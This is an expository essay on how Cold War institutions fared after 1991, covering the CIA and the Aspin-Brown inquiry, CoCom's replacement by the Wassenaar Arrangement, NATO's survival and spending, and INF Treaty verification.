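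Much of the new money is meant to restore production. In October 2024 Los Alamos completed its first pit for the W87-1, a new warhead for land-based missiles. But the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), a research group that favors a stronger nuclear force, wrote that the weapons complex had not been fully operational since 1989 and that a complex able to respond quickly to new needs was perhaps a decade away. It also argued that refurbishing old warheads exercises only some of the skills needed to design new ones, which would mean that stewardship has slowed but not stopped the loss of expertise.

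The future of the testing moratorium is less certain than at any time since the 1990s. In the fall of 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein 2025) points out that the Energy Department tests nuclear weapons, and does so all the time without nuclear explosions. It was unclear whether Trump meant explosions, missile flights or something else. Experts told Losey (*Experts*, 2025) that full American tests would lead other countries to follow and give them a chance to catch up.

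On September 30, 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the laboratories, set off an underground explosion in Nevada using only chemical explosives. It was meant to improve detection of small nuclear tests, according to NNSA (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) linked the experiment to allegations that China was testing in secret. Days later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the U.S. administration was seeking an agreement with China on reciprocal visits to nuclear sites.

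## The intelligence agencies and the 1947 security structure

In September 1991, work on the Soviet Union took up half of the American intelligence budget, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *CIA Faces Hard Structural Choices*. The Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of that year, but every major intelligence agency stayed open. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruited spies abroad and wrote analysis for the president. Within the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepted foreign communications and the National Reconnaissance Office managed spy satellites. The director of central intelligence headed the CIA and was also responsible for coordinating the other agencies, but had clear authority only over the CIA.

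### Moynihan's attempt to abolish the CIA

Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democratic senator from New York, thought the CIA should close. His End of the Cold War Act of 1991 would have given its remaining work to the State Department. He also wanted the government to publish its total intelligence budget, which outsiders put at about $30 billion a year, according to Salon's *Decades of failures* (2013).

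In *Do We Still Need the C.I.A.?*, Moynihan (1991) wrote that for 25 years the CIA had been "repeatedly wrong about the major political and economic questions" it analyzed. His main example was the Soviet economy. He had long dismissed the agency's warnings that Soviet planning might leave the United States behind, and the Soviet collapse seemed to prove him right.

Moynihan also argued that a separate intelligence agency weakened the State Department, which he thought should be the president's main source of information about the world. Dean Acheson, later secretary of state, had also objected to the CIA when it was created in 1947, telling President Harry Truman that nobody would be able to know what the agency was doing or control it. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes Moynihan's bills as an attempt to get what Acheson had wanted.

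McGarr's *Do We Still Need the CIA?* (2015) traces Moynihan's hostility toward the CIA to his time as ambassador to India from 1973 to 1975. In August 1974, after Indian police arrested several people for passing information to CIA officers, Moynihan urged Washington to pull the agency out of the country. He withdrew the request about a month later because senior Indian officials had privately asked for closer cooperation with the CIA while their government was denouncing it in public.

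The U.S. Senate's *Abolition of the Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1995* (1995), Moynihan's second attempt, sets out his proposal most clearly. It would have given the secretary of state one year to write a plan and two years to take over all the CIA's functions and powers. The bill required no cut in staff or spending and left the NSA and the satellite office where they were. It would have ended the CIA's independence without necessarily producing any peace dividend. It would also have put the department that carried out foreign policy in charge of the people who judged whether that policy was working.

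Neither bill came to a vote. McGarr writes that they unnerved more conservative legislators.

### How much the agencies lost

The government kept the intelligence budget secret until the late 1990s, so the earlier figures come from leaks. In January 1993 the Los Angeles Times' *Post-Cold War CIA Fighting for Its Future* reported that congressional sources put that year's total at about $29 billion, after a cut of about $1 billion. The Clinton administration later published the totals for fiscal 1997 and 1998, and *The Aspin-Brown Intelligence Inquiry* (Johnson, 2004) gives $26.6 billion for 1998. If the leaked figure was right, the budget fell by 8 percent in five years, or by 16 to 19 percent after inflation, depending on the price index. The Pentagon's whole budget fell by 14 percent in the same period.

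The best-known figure for staff losses comes from George Tenet, director of central intelligence from 1997 to 2004. He told a congressional inquiry into the attacks of September 11, 2001, that "we lost nearly one in four of our positions" during the 1990s, according to the CIA's *Written Statement for the Record of the Director of Central Intelligence* (2002). That figure covered all the intelligence agencies together, and he gave smaller losses for the CIA alone.

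| Figure | What it covers | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $29 billion in fiscal 1993 | All agencies | Leaked by congressional sources |
| $26.6 billion in 1998 | All agencies | Official total |
| Nearly one in four positions lost in the 1990s | All agencies | Tenet's testimony in 2002 |
| 16 percent of staff lost in the 1990s | CIA | Tenet's testimony in 2002 |
| 18 percent of budget lost after inflation in the 1990s | CIA | Tenet's testimony in 2002 |

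Tenet's figures are official in that he gave them to Congress as director. But he was looking back, he gave percentages without the underlying staff numbers, and he was defending his agency against the charge that it had failed to prevent the attacks. If his figures are accurate, the CIA lost a smaller share of its budget than the Pentagon, whose budget fell by 23 percent between fiscal 1990 and 1999.

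The agencies made many of these cuts by not hiring. By the mid-1990s the CIA had almost stopped recruiting case officers, who find and manage spies, and analysts. The NSA hired no new technologists while communications were changing faster than ever. Not hiring spared current employees but left the agencies with skills suited to the Cold War.

Retraining people was slow. In *C.I.A. Casting About for New Missions* (Sciolino, 1992), the head of the CIA's Soviet analysis office said he could not order someone to research Uzbekistan one day and Latvia the next. The CIA had already cut its Soviet foreign policy staff by two-thirds in two years, and its weapons analysts by a quarter.

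According to Tenet, Congress and successive administrations accepted these losses because they believed the agencies could "surge" in an emergency. In early 1999 the agencies moved more than 800 analysts to support the NATO bombing of Yugoslavia. But a surge only moves people from other work and can't supply experts whom nobody has trained. As with ammunition, officials had counted on a capacity they had not paid to maintain. In 2004 Tenet thought the country was still five years from having the spy service it needed.

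### The Aspin-Brown inquiry

The main official attempt to define the intelligence agencies' purpose followed two embarrassments. In October 1993, fighters loyal to a Somali warlord killed 18 American soldiers in Mogadishu. President Clinton dismissed Les Aspin as defense secretary that December, then made him chairman of a board that advised the White House on intelligence. Aspin wanted to investigate the intelligence failures behind the Mogadishu deaths. In early 1994, the CIA's investigators found that one of its officers, Aldrich Ames, had spied for Moscow for more than a decade.

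Senator John Warner, a Republican whose state of Virginia includes the CIA's headquarters, wanted a different inquiry, which he hoped would restore the agency's morale after the Ames case and answer Moynihan. After failing to talk Warner out of it, Aspin proposed a joint commission in September 1994. The president would choose nine members and congressional leaders eight.

The political scientist Loch Johnson served on the commission's staff and later wrote the fullest account of its work. He was close to Aspin and clearly wanted bolder reforms, and the CIA reviewed his article before publishing it in its own journal. Even so, his quotations from private meetings are unusually frank.

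Aspin told a group of lawyers that the first question was "What is the Intelligence Community for?" His staff and consultants from RAND began by describing what each agency did. After that, they planned to work out what information the country needed, which capabilities that required, and what should change. By the end of April 1995 the staff had conducted 66 interviews.

Nine of the commission's 17 staff members had worked for intelligence agencies, and the staff director, Britt Snider, was a protégé of Warner's. At an early meeting Snider said, "Our goal is to sell intelligence." Warner told the other commissioners in May that the inquiry "was meant to stop" people from cutting the intelligence budget, and that it had already succeeded.

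Aspin died of a stroke that month. Harold Brown, defense secretary under President Jimmy Carter, took over in July. He was reluctant to strengthen the director of central intelligence at the expense of his old department. Aspin had earlier told a commissioner that there would be a "major heart attack" at the Pentagon if the director controlled the whole intelligence budget.

The commission also considered cutting spending. A group led by Lew Allen, a former head of the NSA, recommended a 15 percent reduction over ten years. Representatives Norman Dicks of Washington State, where spy satellites were built, and Porter Goss led the opposition. They had enough votes to defeat the proposal, and Allen gave way. The former intelligence chief was more willing to cut spending than the elected politicians were, which fits Higgs's point about clients defending an agency.

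The final report, which every member signed, came out on March 1, 1996. The commission recommended closer contact between intelligence officers and the officials who used their work, new committees in the White House, and two deputies for the director. It wanted the director to have a say in choosing the heads of other agencies, but not the final word. It also called for early retirements and publication of the total budget, but left Congress and the administration to find further savings. *The New York Times* wrote that the commission had "the spine of a rag doll".

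Congress put some of this into a law that October. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Proposals for Intelligence Reorganization, 1949-2004*, the law created four senior posts to help the director coordinate the agencies. Clinton signed it but objected to several provisions, including three of the posts. By 2003 the Senate had received nominations for only two of the four, and both officials had left. The director could object to the Pentagon's choice of an agency head, but the defense secretary could send the name to the president anyway.

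Johnson calls the commission's immediate effects negligible, though he credits it with making the idea of a stronger director respectable. One reason the immediate effects were so small is that the commission's proposals, unlike the base closure lists, did not take effect by default. Just before the report came out, Warner told Brown that the commission had "fulfilled the original objective".

### Were the new missions real?

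In early 1992 a CIA recruiter told a group of graduates in New Jersey that the work was now so varied that the agency "could probably staff a small university". Sciolino reported that the recruiter spoke for an hour without using the word "Soviet". By then officials were talking about weapons proliferation, drugs, terrorism, AIDS and disputes over water. Moynihan called some of this "organizational maintenance".

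History Today's *The C.I.A. Con-Trick* makes a harsher version of the charge, that the CIA invented one scare after another to win funding. Times Higher Education's *Guardian agents* takes the opposite view, that the need for intelligence comes from long-term relations between states and did not depend on the Cold War. Both views are too general to settle the matter, because the new missions varied widely.

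The need for intelligence on weapons proliferation was real. In the summer of 1991, before the Soviet Union dissolved, the CIA cleared part of a building for a proliferation center, and it soon had almost 100 experts there. Defense Secretary William Perry told the Aspin-Brown commission that stopping the spread of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction had become the country's top intelligence priority. He complained that the agencies had focused on the Soviet Union and given too little attention to Iraq, Iran and North Korea. The Pentagon had chosen two of those countries when it needed new enemies for its war plans.

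Terrorism was also a real danger, as the 1993 World Trade Center bombing showed. Tenet testified that the agencies tripled their spending on counterterrorism between fiscal 1990 and 1999, while their total budget was shrinking. That shift in spending suggests that terrorism was more than a slogan to them.

Economic intelligence is the best test of the self-defense theory. Some members of Congress wanted the CIA to steal foreign companies' secrets for American firms. Dennis DeConcini, who became chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee in 1993, thought it might be worth finding out about an advanced Japanese semiconductor. Stealing such secrets would have been a large new mission with powerful customers, but the CIA turned it down. Its director, Robert Gates, said the agencies would not engage in industrial espionage, though they would watch for foreign governments that cheated on trade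 or stole American technology. Most of the Aspin-Brown commissioners also opposed spying for business.

The order of events is clearer evidence of self-defense, because Warner and Snider had decided to protect the agencies before the commission worked out what the country needed from them. Terrorism can't explain why so much of the old establishment survived, because counterterrorism made up less than 4 percent of the CIA's budget request in 1994 and almost 10 percent of the last request before September 11. Much of the remaining effort went to supporting military operations, which Tenet said always came first.

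The agencies also showed signs of doing too much. CIA case officers told the commissioners that their agency had too many tasks. Joseph Nye, a senior Pentagon official, said he had about five minutes a day for intelligence reports, which gave him "a lot of information, but not a lot of insight". The new dangers justified keeping intelligence agencies, but not necessarily all of the existing ones at close to their old size.

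### The 1947 act and the two agencies that closed

The National Security Act of 1947 created the CIA and the National Security Council, where the president meets senior advisers on foreign and military policy. It also put the armed services under a secretary of defense. All three institutions kept their main powers after the Cold War ended.

Congress strengthened the legal position of the intelligence agencies. In 1992 the chairmen of the two intelligence committees, David Boren and Dave McCurdy, proposed a director of national intelligence who could move money and people among the agencies, including those in the Pentagon. The Defense Department and the armed services committees objected, and the plan failed. Congress instead amended the 1947 act to set out the existing director's powers in law for the first time, as the Senate Intelligence Committee noted. It also gave the other agencies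 basic legal charters. In 1996 it merged several existing offices into a new agency for satellite images and maps.

This is strong evidence for the ratchet effect in legal powers. A defender of the agencies could answer that the 1947 act was a response to the memory of the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor as well as to the Soviet Union. Bobby Ray Inman, a former deputy head of the CIA, told Sciolino that the early agency had needed wide knowledge of the world because nobody knew where the next challenge would come from, and that the 1990s were similar. That is a fair reason to keep a central intelligence agency, but a weaker one for leaving most of the other agencies under the Pentagon, an arrangement that many of the official reviews had identified as an obstacle to coordination.

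Two smaller Cold War agencies did close. The US Information Agency, founded in 1953, ran libraries, cultural exchanges and broadcasts to present the American point of view abroad. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, founded in 1961, advised presidents on weapons treaties and helped negotiate them. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, wanted the State Department to absorb both. In December 1995 the Senate passed the *Foreign Relations Revitalization Act*, a bill to consolidate the foreign affairs agencies, but Clinton vetoed the final version. He later accepted a similar plan, and Congress enacted it in 1998. The arms control agency closed in April 1999 and the information agency that October.

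Their work had not ended with the Cold War. The United States had signed the nuclear test ban treaty only three years earlier. The State Department continued the arms control work and the cultural exchanges, and an independent board took over the broadcasts. Moynihan had proposed something similar for the CIA, which was to abolish the agency but keep its functions within the government.

The difference was mainly political. The two agencies were small, a powerful committee chairman wanted to abolish them, and the department that would inherit their work stood to gain. Warner defended the CIA, and the Pentagon defended the larger intelligence agencies as both their owner and their most important customer.

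### Did the cuts contribute to September 11?

Tenet repeatedly blamed the tight budgets of the 1990s for weakening the agencies before the September 11 attacks. In a 2005 document that the government released a decade later, he wrote that the Clinton administration had badly underfunded them and would not let the CIA put terrorism ahead of other priorities, according to The Washington Times (2015).

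The argument that the 1990s cuts weakened intelligence before the September 11 attacks is partly convincing. Case officers and experienced analysts take years to train, so the hiring freeze of the mid-1990s would still have hurt in 2001. Officers working on terrorism told investigators they were always short of people. In the fall of 1998, after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in Africa, Tenet asked for more than $2 billion a year in extra intelligence funding but received only a small part of it.

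But the agencies were spending much more on counterterrorism by then than at the start of the decade, and they had considered this kind of attack. In 1995 a CIA specialist told a member of Aspin's staff that terrorists would probably fill an airplane with explosives and crash it into a target. Over seven years the agencies circulated about 12 reports on aircraft as weapons, but they had about 20 times as many on car bombs.

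Tenet's account of the failure was also mostly about organization. In the CIA's *Written Statement for the Record of the Director of Central Intelligence* (2004), he admitted the CIA had been too slow to put two of the future hijackers on a watchlist. Four departments and agencies kept separate terrorist databases that could not exchange information, and legal barriers kept criminal investigators and intelligence officers apart. He said "most profoundly" the government had no way to combine what it knew at home and abroad.

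A larger, less overworked staff might have caught the watchlist error, but sharing the names would have cost little compared with the $2 billion a year that Tenet had requested. The cuts probably made the agencies slower and less expert, while the failure to reorganize them did more direct damage. The 9/11 Commission found that the director of central intelligence was responsible for all the agencies' performance but did not control their budgets or senior appointments. It proposed a director of national intelligence, and Congress created the post in December 2004, twelve years after Boren and McCurdy suggested it.

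## Two Western alliances compared: NATO and the export-control committee CoCom

The United States could keep or close its own agencies, but it shared two important Cold War institutions with its allies. The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), founded in 1949, commits its members to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. That same year, the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to limit what they sold to the Soviet Union and other communist countries. CoCom grew to 17 members, made up of every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

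CoCom closed in 1994, while NATO survived and took in new members. Because the two had nearly the same members and the same enemy, a good explanation of NATO's survival should also explain why CoCom closed.

### How CoCom worked

CoCom had no founding treaty and could not force members to follow its decisions. It had a staff of about 20 in an annex to the American embassy in Paris. *The Reincarnation of CoCom* (Lipson, 1999) describes weekly consultations in a basement room.

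CoCom's members kept three lists of controlled goods: one for nuclear items, one for weapons, and an industrial list for dual-use goods such as computers and machine tools. The industrial list caused the most arguments. Adding or removing an item required every member's consent, so one government could keep an item listed even when all the others wanted to drop it.

Individual sales also needed unanimous approval. If a German company wanted to sell a listed computer to a factory in Poland, for example, the German government first had to notify the other members, and any of them could block the sale. Governments also issued import certificates and checked deliveries to make sure goods sold to a friendly country stayed there.

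A hypothetical example shows why governments might want a veto over one another's exports. Two allies can each sell a machine tool to an enemy. Each sale earns the seller $4 million but strengthens the enemy, which adds $3 million to each ally's defense costs. The table shows the results in millions of dollars.

| | B refuses to sell | B sells |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A refuses to sell | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −3, B: +1 |
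| A sells | A: +1, B: −3 | A: −2, B: −2 |

A is $1 million better off selling whatever B does, and the same is true for B. If both sell, each loses $2 million. If each can veto the other's sale, neither sells and neither loses anything.

CoCom members could veto only those sales that were reported to the committee. In the early 1980s a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba and a Norwegian state arms company secretly supplied the Soviet Union with equipment for making quieter submarine propellers.

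### From shorter lists to closure

CoCom's members began relaxing the controls before the Soviet Union dissolved. In June 1990 they cut the industrial controls by a third, and in May 1991 they agreed to halve what remained, leaving about a third of the earlier controls. The 1991 agreement lifted controls on most of the computers that American companies were exporting, according to a White House statement published by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1991). It also reduced controls on microprocessors, machine tools and aircraft.

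The statement gave two reasons for the change: the strategic situation was different, and some technologies had spread so widely that the lists were becoming obsolete. The second would have been a good reason even if the Soviet Union had remained hostile, because an embargo on computers that the enemy can buy elsewhere costs the allies sales without making them safer.

CoCom ended less than three years after the White House said the agreement showed the committee's "continued relevance". On November 16, 1993, its members agreed in The Hague to close it, and it ceased to exist on March 31, 1994.

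Accounts differ on who first pushed to end CoCom. American officials traced the decision to a meeting between President Clinton and Boris Yeltsin in Vancouver in April 1993, while the journalist Michael Lelyveld wrote that Germany had demanded CoCom's end once the Soviet Union broke up. Lipson gives several motives for ending it. Member governments worried about their companies' competitiveness, and many thought the United States had too much control over CoCom. Perhaps most important, the U.S. government had come to believe that the embargo was holding back Russia's market reforms and the conversion of its arms factories to civilian work.

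### Wassenaar's new targets

CoCom's members agreed to keep applying its old control lists under their national laws while they negotiated a replacement. They still wanted some common controls because the Gulf War had revealed how far Iraq's weapons programs had advanced. The talks continued for more than two years after CoCom closed, a period some called "NoCom".

The hardest question was whether to admit Russia, which had contracts to sell Iran submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. In December 1994 the United States reportedly wanted to go ahead without Russia, but the Europeans thought a new body would be ineffective without it. In June 1995 Washington agreed to let Russia participate. In April 1996 Russia nearly wrecked the talks by resisting a rule on how soon members had to report certain sales.

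In July 1996, 33 countries founded the Wassenaar Arrangement, named after the Dutch town where they had held much of the negotiation. According to the Arrangement's own history, the new lists and exchanges of information began that November.

| | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members | 17 | 33 at its founding |
| Purpose | Deny military technology to communist countries | Prevent destabilizing build-ups of weapons |
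| Targets | The Soviet bloc, China and several others | None officially; informally Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea |
| Who decides on a sale | All members, each with a veto | The exporting government alone |
| Staff | About 20, in Paris | About 10, in Vienna |

Wassenaar replaced the veto with a duty to report. If a government approves a sale essentially identical to one another member refused in the past three years, it must tell that member within 60 days. In the hypothetical example, A could therefore sell the machine tool after B had refused to, and B would find out too late to object.

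American officials expected governments to be tempted by such sales and wanted stronger monitoring and enforcement. European governments thought the main problem was that countries had different rules, so they saw penalties as unhelpful. The final design was closer to the European view. Only half the members supplied information on dual-use exports in the first exchange, in September 1996, but participation had improved substantially by March 1997.

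Wassenaar also gave Russia, once the main target of Western controls, a say in what the new controls would cover. Because members set policy by consensus, Russia can block changes to the lists. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls* reports that Wassenaar now has 42 members, most of which regard Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 as a breach of its principles.

### Did cooperation decline?

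Cupitt and Grillot (1997), in *COCOM Is Dead, Long Live COCOM*, found that cooperation among CoCom's members kept growing even after they lost their common enemy. They compared the periods 1985 to 1989 and 1990 to 1994 using six categories of cooperative behavior. Cooperation grew in most categories in the last years of the Cold War and in all six after 1989. Their preferred explanation was that the members had come to see themselves as a community of liberal states.

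This is good evidence against the idea that allies cooperate only when an enemy forces them to, but weaker evidence that a shared identity explains their cooperation. The members had much less to disagree about once they dropped two-thirds of the industrial controls, and they were mostly relaxing rules that their exporters disliked. The study's second period also ends in 1994, before the worst arguments over Wassenaar, in which the same governments disagreed about Russia, Iran and whether to name the countries they were worried about.

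### How American controls outlived their law

The Export Administration Act of 1979, the main U.S. law on dual-use exports, expired without a replacement in August 1994, the same year CoCom closed. President Clinton declared a national emergency, citing the act's expiry as part of the danger, and used emergency powers to keep the export regulations in force.

Those powers came from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets presidents restrict foreign commerce once they have declared an emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2019) traces the law's origins to the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Congress passed during the First World War.

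Presidents had to renew the emergency every year, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*. Congress revived the 1979 act in November 2000, but it expired again in August 2001, and President George W. Bush declared a new emergency. Apart from this break, the regulations depended on emergency powers for "nearly a quarter-century" (Congressional Research Service, 2019), until Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018. That act largely kept the existing system, which the same Commerce Department bureau still runs and which now covers advanced AI chips.

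This is a strong example of Higgs's point that government powers outlast the emergencies that created them. The president kept a Cold War power after its law had lapsed by declaring a new emergency, and Congress eventually wrote that power back into ordinary law. But the lapse does not mean that Congress had decided to give up export controls. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) notes that Congress had struggled for decades to balance national security against the interests of exporters. The power also covered far fewer goods after 1991, so less of the old embargo remained than the power's legal survival suggests.

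### NATO's new tasks and members

NATO's leaders were looking for a new role for the alliance before the Soviet Union dissolved. At a London summit in July 1990, they declared that it "must and will adapt". In 1991 they created a council for talks with their former enemies. The Partnership for Peace followed in 1994, offering those countries joint training and exercises but no promise of defense.

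The alliance then fought for the first time, though not to defend a member. In February 1994 NATO fighters shot down four Bosnian Serb aircraft that were violating a ban on military flights over Bosnia. NATO bombed Bosnian Serb forces in 1995 and afterward led a force of about 60,000 troops to enforce a peace agreement. In 1999 it bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop the government's campaign against ethnic Albanians in Kosovo.

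The Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland joined NATO in 1999 (NATO, 1999). Hungary and Poland had belonged to the Warsaw Pact, as had Czechoslovakia, which the Czech Republic had been part of. Seven more countries from central and eastern Europe joined in 2004.

### Why NATO survived and CoCom did not

One explanation is that NATO had institutions it could use for new purposes. The political scientist Celeste Wallander argued in 2000 that many of its arrangements, such as its shared command and consultation procedures, had always been useful for more than countering the Soviet Union. The operations in Bosnia and Kosovo support this, because an alliance with common headquarters and experience working together could take on peacekeeping much more easily than governments starting from nothing.

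The comparison with CoCom also partly supports Wallander's argument. CoCom's lists and licensing methods were useful for other purposes, and Wassenaar took them over. The veto on sales to communist countries had little use once the members wanted to trade with Russia and bring it into the group. But the ability to adapt was evidently not enough to preserve CoCom. When its members closed it, it was already shifting its attention to weapons proliferation and had set up a forum for cooperation with former target countries, which Lipson sees as a forerunner of the Partnership for Peace.

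Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of the view that states cooperate mainly in response to power and threats, predicted in 1993 that NATO had only years left. When it survived, he argued that the United States had maintained it to preserve American influence over European policy. The United States certainly wanted NATO to continue, but it had also dominated CoCom, and its dominance there was one reason the allies wanted to leave.

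American influence over export controls had always been limited. In CoCom's early years, Congress tied aid for rebuilding western Europe to export controls. The political scientist Michael Mastanduno, whose work Lipson draws on, found that the allies didn't take the threat to withhold aid seriously, because they knew Washington cared more about Europe's recovery than about the embargo. He attributes their cooperation mainly to the Korean War, which brought their views closer together. In the 1990s, the United States also failed to get the stricter successor to CoCom that it wanted.

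The third explanation is that NATO was insurance against a hostile Russia. This fits how eager Poland and its neighbors were to join, and Western governments also spoke of the need for insurance while cutting their forces. But it does not by itself explain why the allies gave up CoCom, because an embargo on military technology would also have been useful against a hostile Russia.

NATO let European governments cut their own forces while keeping an American promise to defend them. CoCom was also meant to protect them against Russia, but it made them give up export sales, and its embargo could damage the Russian reforms that they hoped would make such protection unnecessary. Expanding NATO also risked antagonizing Russia, but it did not deprive Western companies of customers.

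The most convincing explanation is therefore that members wanted to keep NATO as inexpensive insurance. American support made that insurance credible, and NATO's flexible institutions allowed it to take on other tasks in the meantime. NATO also had a legal advantage, because its treaty has no end date and continues unless members leave. However, two cases are too few to show how much each of these differences mattered.

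### Europe's cuts and Britain's Options for Change

The European allies also took a peace dividend. The table shows their military spending as a share of GDP. The first row comes from NATO (1989) and the next five from NATO (1994). The last three rows also include Canada and the countries that joined later, so they are only roughly comparable with the earlier ones.

| Year | Military spending, % of GDP |
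| --- | --- |
| 1989 | 3.2 |
| 1990 | 3.0 |
| 1991 | 2.9 |
| 1992 | 2.7 |
| 1993 | 2.6 |
| 1994 | 2.5 |
| 2014 | 1.4 |
| 2025 | 2.3 |
| 2026 (estimate) | 2.5 |

Germany made some of the largest cuts. Its military spending fell from an average of 3.0 percent of GDP in 1985 to 1989 to 1.6 percent in 1995 to 1999, according to NATO's *Defence expenditures as % of gross domestic product*. French spending fell less, from 3.8 to 2.9 percent of GDP over the same periods. Germany's armed forces shrank from 545,000 people in 1990, the year of reunification, to about 360,000 in 1994.

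Britain, for example, set out its cuts in a plan named "Options for Change", which Defence Secretary Tom King presented to Parliament on July 25, 1990, a week before Bush announced cuts in American forces. According to Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament, King proposed to reduce the regular forces by about 18 percent by the mid-1990s, to roughly 255,000 people. Britain would halve its forces in Germany and keep two air bases there instead of four. The army's contribution to a war in Europe would fall from four divisions to two.

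King kept the parts of the armed forces that would be hardest to replace. Britain would still have four submarines carrying Trident nuclear missiles, three aircraft carriers and about 40 destroyers and frigates. He called a strong defense "our insurance against the unexpected" and planned to keep spare aircraft in case the forces had to grow again. The idea resembled Wolfowitz's plan for rebuilding American forces, but King made the cuts depend on Soviet withdrawals and an arms control treaty.

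Martin O'Neill, speaking for the Labour opposition, complained that the cuts meant little to Parliament "without a price tag". That November the government said it planned to spend 6 percent less on defense in fiscal 1993–94 than in 1990–91, after inflation (Hansard). It ended up cutting spending by about 10 percent, according to figures ministers later gave Parliament (Hansard (1994)).

Personnel cuts were also deeper than King had proposed. The government expected the army to shrink by 26 percent between January 1990 and 1995–96, the air force by 24 percent and the navy by 21 percent, according to Hansard's *Manpower Reductions*. Ministers were still considering parts of a second review, "Front Line First", when they gave these forecasts. An official RAF history of the period has sections titled "Resource-driven changes" and "Treasury savings demands", which suggests that money influenced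 the plan from the start.

British defense spending, like that of the United States, began to fall well before the Berlin Wall opened. It peaked at £28.1 billion in 1984–85, in 1993–94 prices, and was down to £25.6 billion by 1989–90. The government planned £22.2 billion for 1994–95, so more than two-fifths of the ten-year fall came before 1990. Part of the early fall came from lower costs in the Falkland Islands, where Britain had fought a war in 1982. British military spending fell from 4.2 percent of GDP in 1989 to 2.5 percent in 1999, according to NATO's 1989 figures and Forces News' *How has NATO defence spending changed over time*.

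### The reversal after 2014 and 2022

In 2006, NATO's defense ministers agreed on a guideline of spending 2 percent of GDP on defense, but only three members met it in 2014. That year Russia annexed Crimea, and NATO's leaders promised to aim for 2 percent. Military spending by the European allies and Canada then rose by 33 percent after inflation between 2014 and 2022, according to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026). After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, it rose by another 54 percent in three years. Finland and Sweden, which had stayed outside the alliance throughout the Cold War, joined in 2023 and 2024.

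This history supports the insurance explanation. American officials urged Europe for years to spend more, with limited success, and the large increases came after Russia showed that it was dangerous. But American pressure probably contributed to the latest increase. In 2025, when President Trump was demanding that allies pay more, the European members and Canada raised their spending by nearly 20 percent after inflation.

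At a summit in The Hague that year, the allies set a new target of 5 percent of GDP by 2035. NATO (2026) explains that at least 3.5 percent is for core military needs and up to 1.5 percent can go to related purposes, such as protecting infrastructure and computer networks. Spain negotiated an exemption. The core target alone is higher than the 3.2 percent that NATO's European members spent in 1989, when the Soviet army was still in Germany.

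Most NATO members are far from the target of spending 3.5 percent of GDP on core defense. The Estonian research institute ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026) reports NATO's estimate that the European allies and Canada will together spend 2.53 percent in 2026, about the same share as Europe spent in 1994. Only Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Greece are expected to exceed 3.5 percent. Revised figures for 2025 showed that the Czech Republic, Slovenia and Albania had missed even the old 2 percent target, although earlier estimates showed every member meeting it. The looser 1.5 percent target is proving easier. In its *Defence Investment Update* (2026), NATO expects 17 allies to meet it this year.

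The allies are also shifting their military budgets from personnel to equipment. According to CSIS, the average share that NATO members spent on equipment rose from 13 percent in 2014 to nearly 32 percent in 2025, while the share for personnel fell from almost 60 percent to 35 percent.

The American contribution to NATO's defense has become less certain. In June 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a six-month review of American forces and bases in Europe. Janes' *Ankara summit underscores NATO unity as defence spending risks persist* (2026) reported friction over Trump's interest in Greenland and his complaints that the allies had helped too little with military action against Iran. The European allies and Canada now account for about 43 percent of NATO's military spending, up from 30 percent in 2021, and could overtake the United States by the end of the decade if current trends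 continue. But ICDS warns that many official sources expect Russia to be able to challenge NATO militarily long before the 2035 deadline.

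## The Soviet and Russian side of the drawdown

The military threat that NATO was built to meet shrank in two phases. From 1987 to 1991, the Soviet government cut its forces under treaties, or announced cuts and invited the West to match them. After 1991, Russia inherited most of the remaining forces and could not afford to keep them.

| Measure | What it cut | How the other side could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
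| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | 2,692 missiles | Inspectors and satellites |
| Gorbachev's announcement, December 1988 | 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks | Its own intelligence only |
| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), 1990 | More than 50,000 tanks, guns, aircraft and other weapons | Inspectors and exchanges of data |
| START I, 1991 | Long-range nuclear forces, to 6,000 warheads a side under the treaty's counting rules | Inspectors, exchanges of data, satellites |
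| Matching withdrawals, autumn 1991 | Most short-range nuclear weapons | Its own intelligence only |

### The INF Treaty and its inspectors

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a missile with several warheads that could reach all of western Europe. NATO answered with American missiles of similar range. The treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987 banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles, more than twice as many as the United States.

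The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* describes how the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's compliance. Inspectors first counted the missiles at declared sites, 30 to 90 days after the treaty took effect. They then watched crews blow up the missiles or cut them in half. For the first three years, each country could also make up to 20 inspections a year at short notice. Both countries also monitored compliance by satellite, and the treaty forbade hiding missiles from the satellites.

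Either country could still have built new missiles in secret, so up to 30 foreign inspectors lived outside a former missile plant in each, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, and checked vehicles leaving the gates. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* explains that many of the missiles stood on allied territory, so inspections there needed the consent of other governments.

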